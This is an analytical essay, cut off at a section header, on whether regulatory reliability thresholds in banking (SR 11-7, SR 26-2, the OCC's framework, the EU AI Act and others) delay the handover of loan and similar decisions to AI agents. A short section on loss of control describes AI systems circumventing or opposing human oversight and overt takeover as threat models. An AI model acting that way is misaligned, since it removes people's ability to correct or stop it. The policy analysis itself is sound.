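# Whether Sectoral Reliability Thresholds Slow the Handover of Consequential Decisions to AI

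## What a reliability threshold is and what it could change

A reliability threshold is a standard of performance or proof that a system must meet before an institution lets it make or carry out a given decision. Banks, hospitals, airlines and carmakers work under such standards. Regulators wrote some and the institutions wrote others, and many predate the AI systems they now apply to. These standards could affect how far AI takes over decisions such as refusing a loan, prescribing a drug or moving money. If they slow that transfer, people may have more time to notice and correct mistakes. The standards may also push decisions towards firms, suppliers and users that work under lighter rules.

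### One loan at four levels of autonomy

In a 2026 survey, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked British financial firms about agentic AI, which takes actions through software tools over several steps. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) sets out the four levels of autonomy in the results. To see how the levels differ, suppose a woman asks her bank for £9,000 to replace a van.

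At the lowest level of autonomy, the system only recommends. It reads a loan applicant's account history, estimates her chance of default at 11% and recommends refusal, then a loan officer reads the file and decides. One level up, the system acts within fixed rules. If the bank's rule is to refuse anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10%, the system sends the refusal without anyone opening the file. A system with conditional autonomy can also request payslips, query a credit agency, set a price and draft a contract. It must stop for a person's approval at certain steps, and the bank may have made refusal one of them. A broadly autonomous system can approach a customer with an offer before she applies, settle the terms, pay out the money and later cut her credit limit, while staff monitor the totals and step in if something looks wrong.

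An officer who must approve each action is "in the loop", while staff who watch and can intervene are "on the loop". Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, thinks keeping a person in the loop for every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

On paper, the system takes over the decision to refuse at the second level, when the bank lets it refuse without a person. At the third level a person may take that decision back, because the more capable system has to wait for a signature. The levels rank how far a system can act, not who takes a particular decision. A simple scorecard with a cut-off has taken over the refusal more completely than a complex agent that must ask first. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that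 developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Their five-level scale describes the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that the FCA's spectrum has the same two end points. If autonomy is a choice, a bank can keep a very capable system at a low level of autonomy, and a rule can require it to.

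Even at the lowest level, a machine's output can in practice determine a refusal. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a woman whom a lender had turned down after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her that it only sent information to its customers, who made the actual decisions. But the referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse "in almost all cases". On that basis, the CJEU held that producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which in principle forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. The CJEU also found that counting only the bank's act as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would have no duty to explain its logic and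 the bank generally would not have the information to do so.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. Handover, the transfer of a decision from people to an AI system, can therefore be formal or practical. It is formal when an institution permits the system to act, and practical when people approve whatever the system proposes. Practical handover is harder to detect. A high rate of agreement between officer and model does not prove it, since a careful officer and a good model will usually agree. The test is whether the officer catches the model's errors.

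### Which decisions count

A decision is consequential if getting it wrong can seriously harm a person, a firm or the public. Legislators have begun to write narrower definitions into law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers decisions about a consumer's access to lending, insurance, housing, jobs, education, health care and essential public services. It excludes fraud prevention and anti-money-laundering controls, although a wrongly frozen account can hurt a customer as much as a refused loan. It also doesn't cover a bank's own trades, because they are not decisions about a consumer.

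The act applies when a system's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A score or a recommendation can be enough. California's privacy rules start on the same day, but according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, they cover a system only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. If a loan officer reviewed the van buyer's file in this way, the bank's system would fall outside California's rules but remain under Colorado's.

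The US Chamber of Commerce has asked Colorado to narrow its draft presumption about when an output materially influences a decision (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that the outcome matters to banks because they will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers the data behind a refusal and let them correct errors.

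The Colorado act requires notices, records and, where "commercially reasonable", a human review after an adverse outcome, but it is not a reliability threshold because it sets no standard of accuracy that a model must reach before use. Its definition of meaningful review is still useful because it describes a decision that has not passed to the machine. The reviewer considers the primary evidence, has the training and the power to overrule the system, and does not "default to the system output".

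### Number, procedure, norm

Some thresholds are numbers. A bank or its regulator might allow no more than one wrongful refusal in every thousand applications. At a bank that handles 200,000 applications a year, that could mean up to 200 people wrongly refused. The tolerable rate therefore varies with the model's materiality, the bankers' term for how much depends on it. A numerical threshold also needs an agreed definition of failure and a way to count failures. Wrongful refusals are hard to count because a bank never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid.

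Other thresholds are procedures in which the developers document the model, people independent of them validate it by checking that it is sound and fit for its intended use, and a named manager signs off on it. A standard of proof need not specify an error rate either. German law, as quoted in the CJEU's judgment, allows lenders to use a score only if the data are demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a "scientifically recognised mathematical statistical method", which leaves somebody to judge how good the prediction has to be.

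A system can pass such a check and still fail. Epic, a US maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. An essay on AI as a "normal technology" from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University attributes the failure to one of the model's inputs, which was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The tool was in effect detecting sepsis that doctors were already treating, so its accuracy in validation did not carry over to hospital use.

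Professions also have norms about what they tolerate from machines compared with people, and these can bind without being written down. Radiologists might accept a colleague who misses three fractures in a hundred but switch off software that misses two. Their working threshold would then be stricter than a rule that asks only for human-level performance. Norms can also be laxer than the rule. A loan officer who has watched a model do well for a year may stop checking it long before any validator agrees that she can.

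Whatever its form, a threshold applies to a particular decision at a particular level of autonomy. The model that handles the van loan might meet the threshold for recommending a decision but not the one for refusing the loan on its own.

### Four things a threshold could do

A threshold could simply delay the handover. If the bank wants the system to refuse loans by itself and the validators take a year to satisfy themselves that it is reliable enough, the handover happens a year later but is otherwise the same.

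A threshold could instead limit the handover to lower levels of autonomy. The bank would use the system at once, but only for recommendations, because it needs less proof for advice than for action. Total use of AI may then look high. In the UK survey, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but only 2% had broadly autonomous ones. This fits the pattern but doesn't establish its cause. Even with such a limit, the AI could make the decisions in practice if the officer approves everything it recommends.

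Displacement is the movement of an activity, and its risk, to firms, places, suppliers or users under lighter rules. In the SCHUFA case, a company outside the bank made the calculation that settled the loan, and the judges feared that such an arrangement would allow circumvention of the rules. Activity could also move to firms below a size limit. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's rules exempt a business that has less than about $28 million in revenue, handles the personal information of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households and does not earn most of its revenue from selling or sharing such data. Colorado has no such exemption. Activity may also move to customers. The FCA's *Mills Review* predicts that they will gain agents that act on their behalf, and an agent that a borrower runs herself does not need approval from the bank's validators.

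Finally, a threshold could speed up the handover. A manager who would never let an unproven system refuse loans may let a validated one do it, since she can point to the validation if something goes wrong. California offers a small legal incentive in this direction. Businesses must normally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human, but for certain admission and hiring decisions they are exempt if the system works for its purpose without unlawful discrimination. A similar effect may exist in finance. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey in which products with regulatory rules and risk thresholds built into them could "be trusted with higher autonomy" in well-defined, repeatable tasks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a product can have rules built in without passing an independent test, and narrow, repeatable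 tasks are the easiest to hand over anyway.

These effects can occur together. A threshold might delay handover at banks, shift some lending to exempt firms in the meantime, and then speed up handover once the first system passes. Each effect leaves somewhat different evidence.

| Possible effect | What would point to it | What else could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The same decision passes to AI later under the threshold than without it, and handover picks up soon after a system passes or the rule loosens | The late adopters have older computer systems or less money |
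| Limit to lower levels | Firms use AI widely for advice and rarely for action, and the gap is widest in the decisions that the threshold covers | Agents still make too many errors for anyone to let them act |
| Displacement | AI decisions stall at covered firms and grow at exempt lenders, suppliers or customers | The newer firms are cheaper or more convenient |
| Speeding up | Autonomy rises after validation or approval, and more than at firms that lack a clear standard | A better product arrives at the same moment as the approval |

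### Loss of control

The larger worry is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems on matters of great importance. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes the International AI Safety Report's description of systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". This could happen suddenly, through an overt takeover, or gradually, as weaknesses accumulate until some event triggers the loss; *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) calls these "decisive" and "accumulative". Loss of control can also be active or passive. In the active kind, the AI system circumvents or opposes human oversight. In the passive kind, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises it, people delegate important decisions because of competitive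 pressure or strong trust in the system. Handing over decisions about loans and prescriptions one by one looks most like the gradual, passive kind. There is no agreement on how much control people must lose before the term applies. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions and found no consensus that policymakers could use, while *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) holds that people can lose control by degrees to AI far below superintelligence.

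### Why slow adoption proves little

Suppose the bank can hand over loan refusals only when four things are in place: a product that works, data clean enough to run it, a cost below that of the staff it replaces, and a pass under the threshold. The handover then happens at the latest of four dates:

T = max(T_product, T_data, T_cost, T_threshold)

The delay due to the threshold is T minus the latest of the other three dates. If the product is ready and its cost acceptable in 2027, the data are ready in 2028 and validation is finished in 2029, the threshold has delayed the handover by one year. If the data are not ready until 2030, the threshold has caused no delay, even though the bank spent just as long on validation and its managers may complain about it just as much. An outsider sees only T. In practice the delay is even harder to work out, because the dates depend on one another. Validation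 costs money, and a bank may clean up its data only because a validator insists.

The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI spreads slowly where safety matters and that regulation often enforces this limit on its speed, but it also describes causes of slow adoption unrelated to proof of reliability. Electric power did not show up in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Much of an organisation's knowledge exists only in the heads of its staff, where software cannot learn it. The essay calls for more empirical work on why adoption lags.

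Comparisons between sectors do not settle the question either. Finance is heavily regulated, yet the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which 21% of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI, against 16% of firms across the economy. This is evidence against the simple claim that regulation keeps AI out, but it does not show that thresholds have no effect. Finance might have adopted AI faster without them, and firm size may also affect the comparison, since adoption across the economy was more than twice as high in larger firms as in smaller ones. The plan also cites the financial regulators' 2024 survey, which found adoption of around 75%, so the choice of firms and questions can matter more than the difference between sectors.

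Asking firms for their reasons helps, up to a point. DIGIT reports that 34% of respondents in the 2026 survey named limited transparency as a constraint on using AI from outside suppliers. That answer relates to a threshold if a firm's validators cannot approve a model they cannot examine, but not if the firm simply distrusts the supplier.

So the question needs several kinds of evidence. Rule texts show what a bank must prove and for which decisions, but not whether that requirement is the last obstacle to handing them over. Statistical calculations can measure the burden by showing how many trials are needed to demonstrate a given failure rate. Economic theory gives reasons to expect delay or displacement and the conditions under which each should appear. Surveys record how much autonomy firms grant to AI. In experiments, researchers can plant errors in a model's output to see whether human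 reviewers catch them, which is the most direct test of handover in practice. Historical cases and deployed systems allow something closer to a before-and-after comparison. A rule change can reveal the threshold's own effect, provided the product, data and costs stayed roughly the same.

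## What financial rules demand before a model may decide

US bank regulators made such a rule change on 17 April 2026, when they withdrew the guidance under which banks had approved their models since 2011. The replacement does not cover generative or agentic AI. Whether this could have changed the pace of handover depends on what the old guidance called for.

### What a bank had to do under SR 11-7

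The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the 2011 guidance together. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017 with small changes, and the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) gives that version in full. The guidance defines a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be expert judgements, but the output has to be a quantity. A scorecard that puts a borrower's chance of default at 11% is therefore a model, unlike a loan officer's handbook. In a footnote, the regulators also ask banks to keep rigorous controls over qualitative methods.

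Suppose a bank wants to use a new scorecard. Its developers first write down what the scorecard is for and why they chose its data, variables and method, in enough detail that someone unfamiliar with it could understand how it works and where it is weak. They test it on ordinary and extreme inputs. The bank also enters it in an inventory of all its models. The entry lists the products it covers, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid.

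People who did not build the scorecard and have no stake in its approval then validate it. They first check its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense and the data represent the bank's own customers. They also change the inputs slightly to see how much the output moves. If an extra $50 of monthly income cuts an applicant's estimated risk from 11% to 4%, the scorecard is probably unstable.

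Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. In its best-known form, back-testing, the validators use a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Say the scorecard gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default. The bank should then expect about 400 defaults, and if the borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 20

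If borrowers defaulted independently, the total would fall between roughly 360 and 440 about 95% of the time, and 470 defaults would need explaining. But in a recession many borrowers lose their jobs at once, so there could easily be 470 defaults even if the scorecard is sound. Validators therefore have to decide how wide a range is reasonable, and the guidance recognises that back-testing does not always give a clear answer. Back-testing is also slow, because a three-year loan takes three years to show its full outcome. The guidance recommends early-warning measures in the meantime but does not accept them as a substitute.

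Once the scorecard is in use, bank staff check that the data and code are still correct, compare the results with other models, and study overrides, the cases in which a loan officer went against the score. If officers override the score often, or if their overrides regularly improve the results, the scorecard probably needs rebuilding. The bank reviews every model at least once a year and validates any material change before putting it into effect.

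### Who can block a model

SR 11-7 has no numerical pass mark. Each bank sets its own "standards for acceptable levels of discrepancies" and chooses the measure, since a forecast needs to be accurate while a scorecard may only need to rank borrowers correctly. Two banks could therefore find the same error rate in the same scorecard and reach opposite decisions about using it.

The guidance relies instead on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. In its 2011 cover letter, the Federal Reserve explained that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus is tied to the launch date has the wrong incentives. An independent expert can still fail if the head of lending can ignore her.

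Several people can therefore stop the scorecard. The manager who owns it is responsible for getting it validated and approved. Validators can take objections to a superior with enough standing to get them addressed, and risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. If validation finds significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under "very tight constraints", until the deficiencies are fixed. If they can't be fixed, the bank should reject the model. The board decides how much model risk the bank will tolerate, and internal auditors check that the validators did their work on time.

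Control staff can grant temporary exceptions to the block, with deadlines and limits on use. If a bank has too little data to validate a model properly, it can still use the model with other safeguards, as long as it tells users and senior management about the problem. According to the FDIC version, this applies especially to new models and new uses of old ones. One would expect a threshold to delay these cases the longest, so SR 11-7 was less of a barrier to new models and uses than its length suggests. How much it slowed a given bank would have depended on who ran validation there and whether the chief executive backed them.

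The guidance also had limited legal force. Under a general OCC rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, examiners do not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, though they may cite guidance to show what sound practice looks like. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor of the US Congress, found that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, but the act defines "rule" broadly so that Congress can review what agencies issue, and being a rule in this sense does not make guidance enforceable. American Banker's article on the 2026 change, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, therefore goes further than the finding supports when it argues that SR 11-7 carried the full weight of a supervisory expectation whatever its label. Still, examiners could treat badly managed models as an unsafe practice, and a bank that had skipped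 validation would have had a hard time defending itself.

### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The full text is in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the documents withdrawn along with the old guidance, including a handbook for examiners and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

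| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that apply theories and assumptions to produce estimates | Only "complex" ones; simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no theory behind it are out |
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their use of models; the FDIC left out most banks under $1 billion in assets | Mainly those above $30 billion in assets |
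| Validation before first use | Yes, with documented exceptions | Generally, but an urgent business need can justify using the model first |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| A model with severe defects | The bank should reject it | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted" |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |

The statement that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism" drew the most attention, but it changed less than it seems to, given the OCC's general rule on guidance. The wording of the rest probably matters more. In 2026 the regulators mostly describe what banks generally do, whereas in 2011 they wrote about what banks should do. For example, they now call an inventory "common industry practice". They still call for models to be challenged by experts with enough independence and standing to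 get them changed. But they add that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk function, which makes it easier for a bank to shrink a separate validation department.

The definition of model risk has narrowed as well. SR 11-7 referred to adverse consequences in general, such as poor decisions and a damaged reputation, whereas SR 26-2 refers to adverse *financial* consequences. Both documents focus more on the bank's interests than the customer's, but the change matters for refused loans because wrongly turning down a good borrower costs the bank only a little interest income, even if she loses her business as a result.

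A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It says banks should use their own risk management practices to determine the right controls. A scorecard built with machine learning is still covered if it is neither generative nor agentic. Under another footnote, regulators can still act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. The OCC announced that the three agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

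### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess the technologies that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC's bulletin introducing it, *Super Intelligence* (2026), takes its title from an executive order. President Trump signed the order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications. The OCC explains in a footnote that SI refers to the technologies previously called AI, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the term covers even a scorecard built with machine learning.

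The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. To classify a use, a bank may look at those consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", in effect how much power to act the bank has given the system. Technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-following agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This is close to the distinction between capability and autonomy, and it makes handover itself a reason for more control. SR 11-7 tied rigour to a model's complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs, the breadth of its use and its potential impact, but had no direct test of whether the model or a person took the final step.

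The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's client alert, lists factors that could determine the tier, including the decision's seriousness and reversibility, its effect on customers and the bank's finances, the system's autonomy and permissions, and how explainable its results are. An assistant that summarises meetings would rank low on nearly all of these, while an agent that pays out loans would rank high on most, since the bank cannot easily recover the money once a borrower has spent it.

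But a high tier does not require a bank to do anything. The OCC uses "may" and "could" throughout the framework, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the agency does not expect banks to use the document to assess themselves. Banks do not need a separate risk appetite for SI, and examiners should not treat it as a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster advises its clients that the framework still shows what examiners are likely to consider. A cautious bank would prepare for examiners' questions without knowing which answers were good enough.

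The framework covers only banks that the OCC supervises, so it does not apply to agents at state-chartered banks under the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. The OCC also discloses that it used SI to help prepare the framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

### One loan, two systems

Suppose the van buyer applies to a US national bank with $50 billion in assets. The bank could use a conventional scorecard with the same 10% cut-off, or it could use an agent built on a supplier's language model to read her payslips, approve the loan and pay out the money.

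Before April 2026, the scorecard would have gone through every stage of SR 11-7. Little changes under the new guidance, because the scorecard applies statistical theory to produce an estimate and the bank's assets exceed the $30 billion threshold. The validators may have less time and influence, but their method of checking stays the same. At a bank with $5 billion in assets, the same scorecard would usually fall outside the new guidance.

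The 10% cut-off, which turns the scorecard's estimate into a refusal, is a less obvious case. Under SR 11-7, validators would have looked at both the score and how the bank used it. SR 26-2 excludes rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A cut-off derived from an analysis of profit and loss arguably has such a theory behind it, but one that a manager picked because 10% is a round number probably does not. In that case, SR 26-2 gives the least reason to validate the step that takes the decision away from the loan officer.

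The agent fit SR 11-7 awkwardly even before April because its final output is an approved loan and a bank transfer, not a quantitative estimate. A bank could have validated any credit score the agent relied on and put the rest under the controls that SR 11-7 recommends for qualitative methods, or it could have treated the whole agent as a model. American Banker argues that rigid application of SR 11-7 to language models created uncertainty and was "slowing thoughtful deployment". If so, the old guidance delayed some handovers, but the article gives no figures for the delay.

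Suppose the bank had tried to validate the whole agent. Outcomes analysis needs a forecast to compare with events, and the agent makes a series of choices, such as which document to request and whether to believe it. Testing each one separately is not enough. If the agent takes eight steps and gets each right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole sequence without a mistake in

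0.99⁸ ≈ 92%

of cases. Every step could pass a 1% error limit while 8% of loans contained an error somewhere. The true figure could be better, if the agent catches its own mistakes, or worse, if an early misreading of a payslip distorts everything that follows. Either way the bank has to test complete loans.

SR 11-7 asks a bank to validate material changes to a model before putting them into effect, which assumes that the bank decides when the model changes. If a supplier updates the language model every six weeks and validation takes ten, the validators will always be reporting on a version that is no longer in use. The bank could insist on a contract that freezes the version, but would then miss improvements and security fixes. The bank also cannot inspect the model's design. For purchased models, SR 11-7 suggests relying more on sensitivity analysis and comparison with benchmarks, but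 these techniques work less well for a system that accepts any text than for a scorecard with twenty inputs.

The agent's tools can change too. If the bank connects the agent to the system that sets credit limits, it can then cut a customer's limit even though the underlying model has not changed. An inventory organised by model might not record this change. Overrides, which the 2011 guidance treats as a warning sign, also become rare because no loan officer sees most of the cases.

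The model risk guidance has not covered the agent since April 2026, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires the bank to tell an applicant why it refused her, and any conventional score the agent uses is still a model. Since November, OCC examiners have also had a list of questions to ask about the agent. The one document directing banks to check a system independently before its first use, and to reject it if it had severe defects, now applies only in a weaker form. That version covers this bank's scorecard but not the agent, although the scorecard only recommends a figure and the agent moves the money.

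A lending manager who is tired of arguing with validators over a scorecard therefore has an incentive to propose an agent instead. SR 26-2 expects banks to have their own policies, which might stop her, but the guidance itself no longer would.

### Adapting validation to agents

Banks could keep the logic of SR 11-7 and change what they validate. The OCC's framework, including its component on extending model risk management, suggests how this might work. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document an agent's purpose, who can invoke it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it could take and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may repeat this after any material change. The loan agent's permissions would then be part of what the bank approves, so connecting the agent to credit limits would trigger a new assessment.

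The framework also allows a bank to adjust how often and how independently it validates a system, depending on how fast the system changes, whether it gives different answers to the same input, and how much the bank depends on a supplier's updates. This flexibility could make validation stricter or weaker. A bank might rerun a standard set of several thousand test loans after every update, which would be a stricter check than an annual review. Or it might conclude that independent validation is impractical for a system that changes every six weeks, and leave the testing to the team that built it.

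Monitoring after launch would replace part of the approval process. The OCC suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm, and test whether they can detect, contain and suspend a failing agent. A bank could initially cap the size of loan the agent may approve, then raise the cap as evidence accumulates. This seems more workable than a single decision before launch, but it weakens the threshold because the agent is already deciding on real loans while the bank gathers the evidence. For this to be safe, staff supervising the agent would need what the framework calls the "practical ability to intervene", which is hard to maintain when the agent approves loans in seconds.

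Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, goes further and argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. That is plausible for version control, access limits and records of who approved what, because banks have run such controls on ordinary software for decades. It is harder to accept for the agent's central judgement, because software controls can show that the agent stayed within its permissions but not whether it was right to believe the payslip.

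### Britain, Canada, Singapore and the EU

Other regulators started from similar ideas and ended up covering agents. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, defines a model in its supervisory statement SS1/23 much as the American guidance of 2011 did, but allows the output to be qualitative. A recommendation to approve a loan can therefore count as model output even without a number attached. Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods in its guideline E-23. It describes model output as "results", so it doesn't need to decide whether an approval is an estimate. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines specifically for AI, including generative AI and agents. It proposed that firms judge each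 use by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it.

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these that is legislation. It classifies AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The classification depends on the system's purpose rather than the form of its output. The act would cover both the scorecard (if it meets the act's definition of AI) and the agent when they assess an individual, but not when they assess a company. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, govern its data, keep technical documentation and design it for effective human oversight. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Even this act sets no pass mark. It requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and for most credit systems the provider assesses its own compliance.

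| Rule | Legal force | Start date | Would it cover the loan agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Guidance without enforceable standards | 17 April 2026 | No |
| US, OCC framework | Aid for examiners; sets no expectations for banks | 4 November 2026 | Yes, at banks the OCC supervises |
| UK, SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations, with a named senior manager responsible | 17 May 2024 | Probably, at banks with approval to use internal models for capital |
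| Canada, E-23 | Supervisory guideline that OSFI expects institutions to follow | 1 May 2027 | Yes, at all federally regulated institutions |
| Singapore, proposed AI guidelines | Not binding, but MAS can count poor observance against a firm | 12 months after the final text, under the 2025 proposal | Yes |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Binding law with fines | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | Yes, for loans to individuals |

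On paper, an international bank could face a different threshold for the same agent in each country. It might build to the strictest one everywhere, since maintaining several versions is expensive. Or it might launch in the United States first and bring the agent to Toronto or Frankfurt once it had a track record, which would be displacement between countries. That option is more attractive for now because the Canadian and European requirements do not apply until 2027. Differences in legal force may matter less than they appear to in the table. A British bank that ignored SS1/23 would not be breaking a statute, but its supervisor could demand changes or make it hold more capital, and the named manager would have to account for the decision.

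### A gap, or a refusal to write rules too early

One reading of the American guidance's exclusion of agents is that it leaves a gap. American Banker argues that regulators were right to remove a framework that did not fit, but that removing it without a replacement is risky, and that examiners will keep asking questions to which banks have no agreed answer. The gap is also unfortunate because agents can act with the most autonomy, so the guidance leaves out the systems to which people are most likely to hand over decisions.

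The alternative explanation is that the regulators declined to fix rules for a technology they did not yet understand. Rules written in April 2026 would have assumed particular designs, and banks might have spent years documenting features that no longer mattered. Banks must still operate safely and soundly and follow consumer law, and examiners can still look at anything a bank does. The November framework supports this explanation, since it shows that the OCC kept working on the problem and plans regular updates. The American Bankers Association, which represents the industry, welcomed the April guidance as making room for responsible innovation.

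The second reading is persuasive about why the old procedure had to change. Validators had no good way to run conventional outcomes analysis on an agent, and forcing them to try would have produced more paperwork than safety. The reading is less persuasive about the general duty of soundness that remains. That duty usually matters once something has gone wrong or an examiner has noticed that it might, whereas a reliability threshold applies before a system may decide. An examiner can object to an agent before it causes losses, but she has to find it first and then show that the practice is unsafe, with no standard to measure it against.

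The examiner's position has also weakened for a reason unrelated to AI. The OCC and the FDIC have adopted new standards for supervisory warnings and enforcement actions. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes them as shifting examiners' attention from process and documentation to material financial risks. That is sensible for many purposes, but where no number exists, the threshold for a model consists of process and documentation. An examiner who finds that nobody independent tested the loan agent may not be able to do much about it unless she can connect that failure of process to a material financial risk, and the agent might wrongly refuse thousands of good borrowers without ever creating one.

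For the most autonomous systems, then, the exclusion opened a gap in the requirement to prove reliability before use. The OCC has since narrowed the gap with questions but has not set a standard. American banks still have reasons to check agents' loan approvals. Their boards want to avoid losses and lawsuits, and a bank that spent fifteen years building a validation department is unlikely to dissolve it because of an exclusion in a footnote. The gap would matter most at a bank whose validators were already weak or whose competitors had begun to approve loans in minutes.

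### How the threshold held up under pressure

The April change was one of several. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its model risk guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. In December 2025 it proposed applying its stricter risk-governance standards mainly to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, up from the existing threshold of $50 billion (OMB.report). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the OCC would still expect the newly exempt banks to maintain robust risk governance, and that they would be freer to invest in new approaches such as AI for compliance. The rule on supervisory warnings is part of the same programme. The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, called such steps "historic" and a return to risk-based supervision in a release reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank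 Enforcement*.

Regulators attributed SR 26-2 to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The OCC (2026) presented it as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden". Some of this looks like learning. A bank that had to validate a trivial spreadsheet as if it were a credit model was wasting its validators' time, and SR 26-2 lets it concentrate on the models that matter. The exclusion of agents does not look like learning, because neither the guidance nor the OCC's bulletin offers evidence that agents need less checking than scorecards, and novelty would normally be a reason for more. Commercial pressure and politics are both likely parts of the explanation. Banks wanted to use these systems and found the old requirements an obstacle, and in the framework the OCC states its support for the "reasonable adoption of SI" and cites the president's order as the basis.

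SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years, a long time for a document with no statute behind it, but three agencies replaced it on a single day without a vote in Congress. Legislation has not been much more stable. The EU postponed its credit scoring requirements by sixteen months before they had ever applied. However, the PRA has kept SS1/23 in force, and OSFI finished an expanded guideline in September 2025, when the American regulators were already starting to loosen theirs. Regulators do not always yield to pressure, but they may loosen thresholds just as the systems become useful enough for banks to want them badly, which would weaken the argument that thresholds hold back handover.

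The American change could also help to show whether the threshold was causing delay. If it was, agents should have spread faster at US banks after April 2026 than at Canadian or British ones, especially in decisions such as lending, where validation had been strictest. For conventional models, the test could compare US banks just below $30 billion in assets with those just above. Both tests are imperfect because better AI models came out in the same months, the OCC was also loosening other rules, and a bank that expects the next administration to bring back something like SR 11-7 may keep validating its agents as before.

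## How much testing a threshold requires

American regulators let each bank decide how many errors a model may make. A bank that wants a system to take over from its loan officers has to choose a figure and then show that the system meets it. The bank can calculate the figure with a line of algebra, but showing that the system meets it can take anywhere from a few weeks to several hundred thousand years, depending on how rare the failure is.

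### Where replacing a person starts to pay

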